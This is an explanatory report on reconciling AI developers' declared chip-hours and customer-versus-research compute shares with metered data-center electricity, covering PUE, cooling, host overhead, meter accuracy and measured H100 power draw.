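# Checking declared AI compute against data-center electricity use

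## What is declared, what is metered, and why compare the two

AI developers train and run their models in data centers that hold thousands of specialized chips. Governments may soon care how much computing those chips do, and for whom. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. About a week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described one possible tool, a law requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its computing, say 70 percent, to outside customers. Computing used for customers is not available for research on stronger models. According to Semafor, the same group also advocates a temporary joint pause of frontier research by the US and China.

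Rules of this kind require a figure for chip use, which the operator (the company or state body that runs the chips) has first. The operator would declare how many hours of chip use it had in a given period and for what purposes. The verifier, an outside party such as a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government, would then have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

The operator's own logs are weak evidence of what the chips did, because the operator controls the chips and software that produce them. Electricity use is more independent evidence. Every operation on a chip uses energy, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that readings from a separate power meter reach the verifier without passing through any hardware or software that the operator controls. The verifier can therefore work out how much energy the declared computing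 should have used and compare it with the metered energy. This comparison is called a reconciliation, and the difference between the two figures is the residual.

### Chips, hours, operations and uses

Accelerators are the processors, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, that do most AI computing. One widely used model, NVIDIA's A100, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so 10,000 accelerators running through a 30-day month add up to 7.2 million chip-hours. Chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so operators who declare them are reporting something they already count.

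The usual unit for an amount of AI computing is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An A100 chip at its peak rate does about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour, so a model at that threshold would take at least 89 million A100 chip-hours. In practice, chips run below their peak. According to Baker and colleagues, AI work achieves anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of the peak rate, depending on the job, the hardware and the code. The same number of chip-hours can therefore represent very different amounts of computing, which makes a declaration in FLOP harder to check against a meter than one in chip-hours.

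Watts measure the rate at which equipment uses energy, and kilowatt-hours measure the total it uses. Equipment that draws 1,000 watts for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour, and a million kilowatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour. A declared monthly total corresponds to kilowatt-hours, while second-to-second changes in watts are a different kind of evidence.

Training is computing that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 A100 chips about 74 days at half their peak rate, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 200 billion operations for each one.

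Developers use inference for customer serving, in which the model answers people outside the company, and for research use, in which the developer runs experiments, evaluations, data generation and AI research agents for itself. Much of the computing for research use is inference. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a frontier lab, starts from a scenario in which customers get 45 percent of the computing and research of all kinds, including the training of new models, gets 55 percent. The same machines can often do either, and Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

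### Three ways a declaration can be wrong

Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators, which were busy for 5.0 million of a possible 7.2 million chip-hours in one month. Serving customers took 3.2 million chip-hours and research took 1.8 million, so the customer share was 64 percent, short of a 70 percent minimum. For simplicity, assume that each busy chip-hour uses exactly one kilowatt-hour and that nothing else on the site draws power, so the meter records 5.0 gigawatt-hours. The operator can make its declaration show that it met the minimum in three ways.

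| Declaration | Customer serving (million chip-hours) | Research use (million chip-hours) | Customer share | Energy implied (GWh) | Residual (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Leaves out research hours | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Invents customer hours | 4.2 | 1.8 | 70% | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Relabels research as serving | 3.5 | 1.5 | 70% | 5.0 | 0 |

If an operator leaves out research hours, the declared total is too low. The omitted work still used electricity, so the meter shows more than the declared work can account for. An operator who hid a training run above some reporting threshold would leave the same kind of surplus.

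Real residuals are much less tidy than this because cooling and other equipment also draw power (the standard correction is a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE), and the energy used in a busy chip-hour depends on the job. The verifier therefore has to allow for the most energy the declared work could legitimately have used, and only a metered total above that ceiling is suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues build their analysis on this one-sided test. Its value depends on how much undeclared work could fit under the ceiling without being detected.

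If an operator invents customer hours, the declared total is too high. Six million busy chip-hours require some minimum amount of energy, so a meter reading below that minimum shows that the declaration is false. A reading at the expected level proves much less, because the operator could have run throwaway calculations until consumption matched the declaration. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work ran, since a power meter cannot confirm it. Throwaway calculations would tie up chips that the operator presumably wants for something else, so filling the invented customer hours with research seems more tempting.

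In that case the total is correct and only the split is wrong. The site's energy total combines all jobs and does not show how much energy each use consumed. Relabelling 0.3 million chip-hours, as in the last row of the table, changes the implied energy only if the two uses draw different amounts of power. If research drew 10 percent more per chip-hour, the shift would be 0.03 gigawatt-hours, or 0.6 percent of the month's total. A one percent uncertainty in the site's expected total would hide it. Detecting the kind of work from the pattern of power draw might do better, but it needs far finer readings than a monthly total.

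As meters get better at exposing false totals, a dishonest operator has more reason to declare the true total and lie about what the compute was used for.

### How the idea developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early detailed design for checking AI rules through hardware, proposed that each chip's firmware occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check the saved weights from a sample of chips against those records. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Such a system could support several kinds of rule, including limits on the total chip-hours used to train a model. Shavit also noted that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware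 and differ at most in code and data. This makes the two hard to tell apart by inspecting chips, and even harder with a power meter.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists electricity monitoring as one of ten verification methods. A country could use it without the other side's permission, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. The verifier would convert the energy reaching a data center into an approximate number of FLOP, then judge whether the site was larger than an agreement allowed. Wasil and colleagues thought that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations and could be evaded, for example by masking the site's consumption or placing the data center inside a power plant.

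Economists have used a similar check on China's reported growth, comparing it with the country's energy consumption and reading gaps between the two as a sign that the growth figures were exaggerated. The logic carries over to AI compute, since both checks compare a self-reported figure with a physical quantity that should move with it. But economists suspected China of reporting too much growth, while a country hiding an AI project would report too little compute.

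Checking a declaration about a known data center differs from searching for oversized or secret ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such checking as a form of bookkeeping. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier tests the registry, for example by re-running part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart doubted that jobs could be sorted by measures such as power consumption when a state is trying to deceive the verifier, but thought it might work if the verifier also had temporary access to the code.

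Baker and colleagues made this bookkeeping part of a larger scheme, in which the verifier must establish that the declared work is genuine and follows the rules, that no other sizable work ran in the known data centers, and that no hidden data centers exist. Power meters help mainly with the second task. One version meters each server's power supply to count the hours in which its chips were active. The verifier then divides the declared operations by the number a chip can realistically perform in an hour. On A100s running at half their peak rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would account for about 18 million chip-hours; if the meters showed 25 million active chip-hours, the operator would have to explain the other 7 million or so. A second version estimates operations directly from the power readings, and a third compares each job's power pattern with the pattern expected for that kind of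 job.

Electricity has many uses besides AI, and Baker and colleagues give this as a reason to keep accounts of compute rather than power. Their scheme uses meters to count chip use at sites already known to hold AI chips, and even there they expect small amounts of undeclared work to fall within the margin of error. Kimpson and colleagues, who took measurements on A100s, concluded that power readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computing was done.

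### What developers would declare

Most of this work focused on training runs. Proposals from 2026 are broader and cover how a developer divides its computing between its own research and its customers. The reason is the automation of research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that computing could shift toward internal inference, where a model works for its own developer, as AI systems design and run more of the experiments. They propose that companies track their computing in FLOP under four headings: pre-training (the long first stage of training), experiments, internal inference and external deployment. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of the figures, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. They rate the metric as relatively straightforward for companies, although systems to classify the use still have to be developed.

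Other proposals divide research into finer categories. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates the computing used for experiments that humans designed and coded from the computing used for those that AI models designed and coded. It also compares spending on inference for research with the salaries of human researchers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers the usage, capabilities, safeguards and governance of internal models, and suggests that developers could disclose these in public documents or in non-public reports to regulators. Almost none of this can be checked against an energy total, because a meter can at best check the sum of the categories, and an experiment that a human designed may run exactly the same code as one that an AI system designed.

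In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, asked companies to publish how they actually divide their computing among the stages of training, other research and commercial inference. It did not want a legal mandate, and noted that US federal and state law currently barely requires such disclosure. AI Futures Project would make the shares binding. Besides the minimum for customers, it suggests that 25 percent go to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. Auditors with access similar to a privileged employee's would check that claimed customer inference is real.

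Even accurate labels can mislead under such a rule. A developer could sell computing to an outside firm, have the firm use it to generate training data, and then take the data back. The chip-hours would count as customer serving even though the benefit went to research. AI Futures Project proposes banning developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customer data, but people inside the company would again have to do the checking.

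Company accounts already show roughly how spending on compute is split. Gan reads one frontier lab's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That is not quite the same as research use, because it can include serving free chatbot users, who also count as customers here. A dollar of compute spending also does not buy a fixed number of chip-hours, so a verifier would need the underlying hours before comparing such a figure with a meter.

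## From the site's electricity meter to the computing equipment

A site's electricity meter records the energy used by the accelerators, along with the energy that transformers and batteries lose as heat and the energy used by cooling, ordinary processors, disks and network switches. The verifier has to subtract everything except the accelerators' consumption before comparing the reading with the declaration. If the verifier subtracts too little, an honest operator will appear to have hidden work, and if the verifier subtracts too much, hidden work can go undetected.

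### Losses on the way to the servers

Electricity usually reaches a large data center at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts, and transformers lower the voltage in stages to a few hundred. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start. Many UPS units convert all the power from alternating to direct current and back, losing several percent of it. Newer ones can pass most of the power straight through and lose about 1 percent. Switchboards and cables carry the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. There, power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that circuit boards need.

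Leaving cooling aside, one kilowatt-hour (1,000 watt-hours) shrinks along this path roughly as follows.

| Step | Loss, efficient site | Left (Wh) | Loss, older site | Left (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility connection | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Transformers | 1% | 990 | 2% | 980 |
| UPS | 1% | 980 | 6% | 921 |
| Distribution to the racks | 0.5% | 975 | 2% | 903 |
| Server power supplies | 4% | 936 | 8% | 831 |

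The UPS and distribution losses for the efficient site are the best-practice assumptions in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026). The 4 percent figure for power supplies comes from *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's AI chips. The other figures are typical engineering values. The circuit board converts the voltage once more, to about one volt at the chip, but the loss from this step usually counts as part of the accelerator's power draw.

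These percentages change with load. A transformer's core uses some power whenever it is switched on, even at low load, and data centers keep spare UPS capacity that runs well below its most efficient level. An inspector can still determine these losses fairly well, because manufacturers publish efficiency curves and meters on each side of the equipment measure the loss directly.

Large batteries can shift a site's grid consumption from one hour to another. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) models a site's grid draw at any moment as the sum of the power used for computing, cooling and battery charging, with the charging term negative when the batteries discharge. Over a month, these shifts mostly cancel out, apart from the energy lost in charging and discharging. Power that the site generates for itself is a bigger problem because it never passes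 through the utility's meter.

### Power usage effectiveness

The industry sums up the overhead of a site in one ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total site energy ÷ energy delivered to the computing equipment

The numerator of PUE includes cooling, lighting and the electrical losses upstream of the servers. The denominator includes servers, storage and network equipment. Koomey explains in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* that at a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing comes with another 0.2 kWh for everything else. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0. Before any cooling, the electrical losses in the table bring PUE to about 1.03 at the efficient site and 1.11 at the older one. These figures exclude losses in the server power supplies, which PUE counts as computing energy.

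A verifier can divide the site meter's reading by the PUE to get the computing equipment's electricity use. If the meter shows 5.5 gigawatt-hours for the month and the PUE is 1.10, the computing equipment used 5.0 gigawatt-hours. But calculating a PUE requires metering the computing equipment, and a verifier with trustworthy readings from that equipment would not need the PUE. With only the site meter, the verifier must take the ratio from the operator or estimate it from the building's design and the weather.

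An operator hiding computing would want to overstate the PUE. Declaring 1.15 instead of 1.10 at this site would make about 0.22 gigawatt-hours of computing electricity look like overhead. At one kilowatt-hour per busy chip-hour, that is enough for about 217,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the month's work.

An average PUE is a poor guide to any one site. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the Uptime Institute's annual survey of data-center operators, reports an average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007, when the industry group The Green Grid introduced the metric. Many of the surveyed sites are small and old. Giving larger sites proportionally more weight lowers the average to 1.36, according to the Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

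AI sites have a lower power usage effectiveness (PUE) than data centers overall because they are newer and more of them use liquid cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 2024 US average was 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment and 1.45 for all data centers, and projects that these will fall to 1.136 and 1.36 by 2030. Its figures come from a model of cooling systems and building types. The closest measured value is the fleet average of 1.09 that Google reports for 2025, though that fleet also does a lot of non-AI work.

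Even within one company, PUE varies enough between sites to matter. For the twelve months to March 2024, Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* lists a PUE of 1.07 for a campus in the Netherlands, 1.18 for one in Singapore, and 1.09 for the fleet average. Applying the fleet average to the Singapore campus would overstate its computing energy by 8 percent. Donnellan and colleagues regard PUE as best suited to tracking a single site over time, and a verifier should use it the same way.

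### Cooling, weather and load

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and removing that heat is usually the largest part of the overhead. Air-cooled data centers use fans to push chilled air past the servers, while liquid-cooled ones run coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. Liquid carries heat much better than air, so the coolant can be fairly warm and still cool the chips. The site can then release the heat outdoors for much or all of the year without running chillers, the refrigeration machines that use most of the energy in conventional cooling.

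Zhang and colleagues simulated air and liquid cooling in 57 cities. At typical operating temperatures, liquid cooling used 25 to 56 percent less energy than air cooling, depending on the climate and on how the building released its heat. Data centers with cooling towers, which evaporate water, could run without chillers almost all year in every climate zone if the coolant entered the racks at 33 °C. Those with dry coolers, which use no water, needed coolant at 49 °C for the same result. Under the best conditions, the total PUE was 1.07 or 1.08 with current equipment.

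*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a PUE range of 1.05 to 1.4, depending on outdoor conditions, for sites that cool with outside air. PUE varies much less from place to place among sites that rely entirely on mechanical cooling.

An annual average PUE does not show this variation. Ren and colleagues describe a simulated liquid-cooled AI site that uses no water for cooling. Its annual PUE stays below 1.05, but its PUE often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. These high-PUE periods often last 5 to 12 hours a day over several months.

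Measurements from Google's two Nevada campuses show the same effect. The Storey County campus, which uses dry cooling, had a PUE of 1.12 in the first quarter of 2024 but 1.17 over twelve months, so the other three quarters must have averaged nearly 1.19. The Henderson campus, which cools by evaporating water, recorded 1.07 and 1.08 for the same periods in a considerably hotter climate. If a verifier applied Storey County's annual figure to every month, an operator that declared all its computing would still appear to have used too much electricity in July, and in January it could hide several percent of extra work. A monthly reconciliation needs a PUE for that month, ideally calculated hour by hour from temperature records.

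PUE also rises when a site is lightly loaded, because part of the overhead stays the same at any load. Suppose a site built for 100 megawatts of computing has 4 megawatts of fixed overhead, plus 6 percent of whatever the computing equipment draws. At full load its PUE is 1.10. At 30 megawatts of computing, the overhead is 5.8 megawatts and the PUE is 1.19, although nothing has become less efficient. Published averages tend to miss this effect. According to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, the company's average includes large sites only "once they reach stable operations", which leaves out new ones that are still filling up. For a site declared mostly idle, a verifier would do better to estimate fixed and variable overhead separately than to multiply by a single ratio.

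### What counts as computing energy

Server fans draw power from the server's own supply, so PUE counts them as computing equipment even though they only provide cooling. They can use a tenth or more of an air-cooled server's power. Replacing them with liquid cooling reduces the site's total consumption but also reduces the denominator of PUE, so PUE improves by less than total consumption does.

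PUE can fail to reflect much of the energy saved by a change in cooling. In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026), a simulated switch from air to warm-water cooling reduced annual PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and total energy by 37.9 percent. With computing energy unchanged, that drop in PUE would have saved only about 13 percent, so energy on the computing side must have fallen by around 29 percent. A verifier who adjusted the PUE after such a conversion but kept the old figure for energy per chip-hour would greatly overestimate the site's consumption.

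Zhang and colleagues found that warmer coolant saves cooling energy but makes the servers draw more power, so the coolant temperature that gives the lowest PUE does not always give the lowest total electricity use.

Operators also have some choice about where to draw the site's boundary. Google (2012) noted that it could have reported a PUE as low as 1.06 at its most efficient location by counting only the data center and its cooling equipment, a narrower boundary than the one it used. A declared PUE is of little use unless the verifier knows which meters were used for the numerator and denominator.

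### Equipment that is neither cooling nor accelerator

Dividing the site's metered energy by the PUE gives the energy used by all the computing equipment, and much of it goes to equipment other than accelerators. Every group of accelerators needs a host, an ordinary server with processors, memory and network cards that feeds them data. Schneider and colleagues measured the average power of Google's TPU machines with and without the host. A machine with four TPU v5p chips averaged 2,176 watts. The chips used 331 watts each, or 1,324 watts in total, and the host used the other 39 percent. The host's share was 55 percent in a machine with eight of the smaller TPU v5e chips, and between 39 and 55 percent in three other models.

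These are averages over machines in everyday use, including times when the chips were lightly used, so the host's share would be smaller under heavy load. But components other than the accelerators also use much of the power in NVIDIA's hardware. Its DGX H100 server has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, of which the eight accelerators account for 5.6 kilowatts.

The same gap appears across a whole site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, while each chip is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. The 300 megawatts is a power requirement, not a meter reading, but it suggests that less than half of the site's power is for the accelerators. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports NVIDIA's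 claim that as little as 60 percent of the power data centers consume does actual AI work. Failures and restarts account for 10 percent in that estimate. Some of that energy would still count toward busy chip-hours, since a chip that repeats lost work is in use.

Network switches are a smaller and more predictable load. Smith and colleagues estimate that networking used 4.5 percent of US data-center electricity in 2024. Cooling and other infrastructure used 31 percent, so networking made up about 6.5 percent of the electricity used by computing equipment. Mytton points out in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that a network device's consumption depends on its number of ports and little on how much traffic it carries. A verifier with a list of the switches could therefore treat them as a nearly constant load.

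Separate storage systems and processor-only servers are harder to allow for. Smith and colleagues count a class of AI servers with two processors, extra memory and no accelerators, and assign them entirely to inference. These servers can do AI work that adds to the meter reading but adds no accelerator chip-hours to the declaration.

All of these uncertainties grow when AI shares a building with ordinary cloud computing. According to RCR Wireless, Google has said that its growing electricity needs also come from Cloud, Search and YouTube. If a campus uses 50 gigawatt-hours a month for ordinary services and 5 for AI, a 5 percent error in the verifier's estimate for the ordinary services is 2.5 gigawatt-hours, or half of the AI load. The site meter at such a campus is almost useless for checking a declaration about AI.

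Some data centers rent space to several companies, and the landlord cannot explain what ran on the tenants' servers because it neither owns nor controls them. Ren and colleagues report that these data centers account for more than half of US data-center energy use. But landlords often meter each large tenant's electricity for billing, and they have less reason to falsify the readings than the AI developer does.

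### How accurate the meters are

The meters add little uncertainty. ANSI C12.20, the American standard for high-accuracy electricity meters, defines classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, named after the percentage error they allow under normal operating conditions. The international standard IEC 62053-22 has classes with the same numbers. At a large site the voltage and current are too high for a meter to measure directly, so instrument transformers first scale both down. A common grade of transformer allows 0.3 percent error. If a class 0.2 meter and both of its transformers were all off by their maximum in the same direction, the reading would be off by 0.8 percent.

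For a site that uses 5.5 gigawatt-hours in a month, 0.8 percent is 44,000 kilowatt-hours. If the verifier knows only that the PUE is between 1.05 and 1.15, the computing energy could be from 4.78 to 5.24 gigawatt-hours, a range of about 455,000 kilowatt-hours. Uncertainty about hosts, storage and shared cloud equipment adds to this. Any steady bias in the meter also cancels out when the verifier compares months at the same site, but the PUE changes with the season.

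At the largest sites, a small error in PUE equals the power use of many chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the biggest site it tracks, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing power. An error of 0.05 in its PUE would be about 52 megawatts, enough for about 35,000 accelerators at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts of site power per chip.

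### Where to put the meters

Moving the meter closer to the chips removes these unknowns one at a time, but each step requires more access to the building.

| Meter location | What the reading no longer includes | What it still includes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | – | Everything that draws grid power | Utility records; no entry to the site |
| Data hall | Transformer and UPS losses, central cooling, other halls | All computing equipment in the hall, often its fans | Electrical rooms and circuit plans |
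| Rack | Hall fans and lighting; racks of storage, switches and cloud servers | Hosts, server fans, power-supply losses, switches in the rack | The hall itself, with a meter on every rack feed |
| Server | Other servers and switches in the rack | Host processors, memory and fans | Every server, or the operator's own sensors |

Metering the hall instead of the whole site removes most of the uncertainty about cooling, provided that the cooling plant has its own circuits. In a building that mixes AI with other services, metering each rack matters more. AI servers usually fill whole racks, so rack meters can usually separate their electricity use from that of other services. Rack and server meters both leave the host's share to be estimated, but server meters also show which machines were working, information that Baker and colleagues' scheme for counting active chip-hours relies on.

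Measuring closer to the computing equipment requires many more meters. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, which Smith and colleagues describe, a rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 servers, so a site with 10,000 accelerators would need about 139 rack meters or 2,500 server meters. Servers in such racks share their power supplies, which also makes the rack the most natural place for an outsider to attach a meter. Small meters are usually less accurate than billing meters, and the sensors inside server power supplies may be off by a few percent. Averaging thousands of readings largely removes random errors, but not a bias shared by all sensors of the same model.

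Meters inside the building can miss a circuit that the verifier doesn't know about, but the site meter will include it if it runs on grid power, so the two kinds of meter work best together. Subtracting the rack readings from the site reading gives the overhead, which should vary with the weather and the computing load. A rack of undeclared accelerators connected to a cooling circuit would appear as extra overhead. At a site with 139 declared racks, one hidden rack of the same kind would raise the apparent PUE by about 0.007. Hot weather could do the same, so a single hidden rack might go unnoticed. Twenty hidden racks would raise it by about 0.14 day and night, which is much harder to attribute to the weather.

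Detailed metering already exists. Google said in 2012 that it calculated PUE from hundreds of meters throughout its data centers, and it now records power for each tray in its AI machines. A tray is a removable unit that holds either the host or four chips. Schneider and colleagues used a central database that stores the average power from each tray's power supply over every five-minute interval. These averages are enough to calculate total energy use, but they don't show how power changes from second to second during a training run. To calculate a machine's energy use, they added up the energy used by its trays, including an estimated 4 percent conversion loss. They excluded racks and network equipment, and used a company-wide average PUE of 1.10 to account for cooling.

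Collecting such data across a whole fleet is evidently practical, but the operator owns the sensors and the database, so the records are not independent evidence. Some readings were missing, for instance because a sensor had failed, and Schneider and colleagues left those cases out. Leaving them out has little effect on an average, but in a reconciliation, undeclared work could have run on those machines. The verifier would therefore have to account for every gap or assume that the machine was running at full power.

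## From chip-hours to kilowatt-hours

Once the verifier knows how much energy the computing equipment used, it must work out how much the declared chip-hours should have taken. That depends on how much power a chip draws when working and when idle. Idle chips still use electricity, so part of every meter reading is unrelated to the declared work.

### The chip-hour equation

Suppose a site has N accelerators switched on for T hours. They are busy for a total of H chip-hours and idle for the remaining N·T − H. Let P<sub>busy</sub> be the average power per chip while busy and P<sub>idle</sub> the average while idle. Both include the chip's share of the rest of its server: processors, memory, fans and losses in the power supply. The energy used is then

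E = H·P<sub>busy</sub> + (N·T − H)·P<sub>idle</sub>

which rearranges to

E = N·T·P<sub>idle</sub> + H·(P<sub>busy</sub> − P<sub>idle</sub>)

The site would use the energy in the first term even if no chip did any work all month. The second term is what the work adds. Solving for the busy chip-hours gives

H = (E − N·T·P<sub>idle</sub>) ÷ (P<sub>busy</sub> − P<sub>idle</sub>)

In the earlier example, a site's 10,000 accelerators were busy for 5.0 million of a possible 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. A draw of 0.99 kilowatts per chip when busy and 0.23 when idle is realistic for some servers built around NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. At those rates, the site would use 5.46 gigawatt-hours in the month, including about 0.51 for idle chips.

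An error in any input changes the answer, but by very different amounts. For this site, the effects of a 1 percent overestimate are:

| Input set 1 percent too high | Change in inferred busy chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Metered energy, E | +1.4% |
| Busy draw, P<sub>busy</sub> | −1.3% |
| Number of chips, N | −0.4% |
| Idle draw, P<sub>idle</sub> | −0.1% |

A 1 percent error in energy changes the estimate about as much as a 1 percent error in busy draw. The verifier can meter energy quite precisely but may not know busy draw to within 20 or 30 percent, so busy draw is usually the least certain input.

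Errors in metered energy and idle draw matter more at a site that is mostly idle. If the same chips were busy for only 1.0 million hours, a 1 percent error in metered energy would change the estimate by 3.2 percent, and a 1 percent error in idle draw would change it by 1.9 percent. Errors also grow when idle and busy draw are close together, because the equation divides by the difference between them. Schneider and colleagues cite an estimate that idle machines use about 60 percent of their average power. Average power is lower than busy power, so the ratio of idle to busy draw would be below 60 percent, but it could be well above the 23 percent assumed here.

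### Why rated power is a poor stand-in

The easiest figure to find for a busy server's power draw is the manufacturer's rating, which data centers use to plan power and cooling. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including 0.7 kilowatts for the chip itself.

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) compared that rating with the power drawn by one such server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They measured power at the rack's power distribution units, so the figures include the server's fans and processors. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a 13-billion-parameter language model based on Llama 2. In a stress test meant to push the accelerators, processors and memory as hard as possible at the same time, it drew at most 8.48 kilowatts, 17 percent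 below its rating.

If the verifier at the example site used the rated 1.28 kilowatts as the busy draw, the equation would give 3.6 million busy chip-hours instead of 5.0 million. An operator could then leave out more than a quarter of its work and still appear to have declared everything. If the verifier used the 700-watt rating of the chip alone, which leaves out the rest of the server, the equation would give 8.1 million busy chip-hours, more than the site's chips could supply in a month.

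Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, tested both shortcuts on a wider set of jobs. They combined the Brookhaven readings with published benchmark power data from a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, for training on up to 64 servers. Multiplying hours by the server's rating gave energy estimates with an average error of 37 percent, compared with 27 percent using the chips' rating. The jobs that used the most power averaged 76 percent of the server's rating.

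They also fitted a formula that estimates power as idle power plus an amount that depends on how many operations each server performs in one training step. Its average error was about 11 percent, and about 5 percent on four jobs left out of the fitting. A verifier could use such a formula only if the operator disclosed the model's dimensions and the number of examples it processes at once. For a hypothetical 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s, the formula gave 49 gigawatt-hours for the whole site, while a calculation from the servers' rated power gave 68. At the formula's rate, the 19 gigawatt-hour difference is enough to train on the same chips for another 35 days.

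### What servers draw in practice

Two other groups have measured H100 power use in different ways. Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *Cooling Matters*, ran the same training jobs on an air-cooled and a liquid-cooled server, each with eight H100s, and logged the power of the whole server every 20 seconds through its built-in management system. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, used servers with four H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. They read the accelerator and processor sensors ten times a second, often enough to capture rapid changes, but these readings leave out fans, memory, network cards and power-supply losses.

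| Hardware and activity | Server draw (kW) | Per chip (kW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, idle | 1.86 | 0.23 | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
| Same server, image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 0.59 | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
| Same server, image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 0.78 | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
| Same server, training with Llama 2 13B | 7.92 | 0.99 | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
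| Same server, stress test | 8.43 | 1.05 | Latif and colleagues, 2024 |
| 64 servers with eight H100s each, training GPT-3 175B | 7.67 | 0.96 | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Eight H100s, air-cooled, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 6.19 | 0.77 | Latif and colleagues, 2025 |
| Eight H100s, liquid-cooled, same job | 4.98 | 0.62 | Latif and colleagues, 2025 |
| Four H100s, idle, accelerators and processors only | 0.42 | 0.10 | Vercellino and colleagues |
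| Four H100s, serving Llama 3 70B, accelerators and processors only | 2.8 | 0.70 | Vercellino and colleagues |

The two idle figures, 0.23 and 0.10 kilowatts per chip, differ mainly because the instruments covered different equipment. The servers were not identical, but much of the gap must come from fans, memory and conversion losses that on-chip sensors miss. A verifier who combined a rack meter's reading with an idle figure from on-chip sensors would mistakenly count that overhead as power used for computing.

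The power that busy chips draw depends heavily on the job, even on the same chips. In the 2024 tests, the image classifier was trained the same way with batches of 512 images and with batches of 4,096. With the small batches, the chips were in use only 36 percent of the time, and the run took almost 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With the large batches, it took just over 5 hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. The small-batch run therefore used about five times as many chip-hours but only about four times as much energy.

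The share of time the chips were in use does not determine their power draw either. The Llama 2 job kept the Brookhaven chips in use 93 percent of the time and drew 7.92 kilowatts, while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the air-cooled server in the 2025 tests kept the chips in use 95 percent of the time and drew only 6.19 kilowatts. The usual utilization counter records whether a chip is running anything at all, even if much of its circuitry is idle. Schneider and colleagues report that the power draw of TPU v4 chips deployed in Google's fleet can vary by 60 percent with utilization and software.

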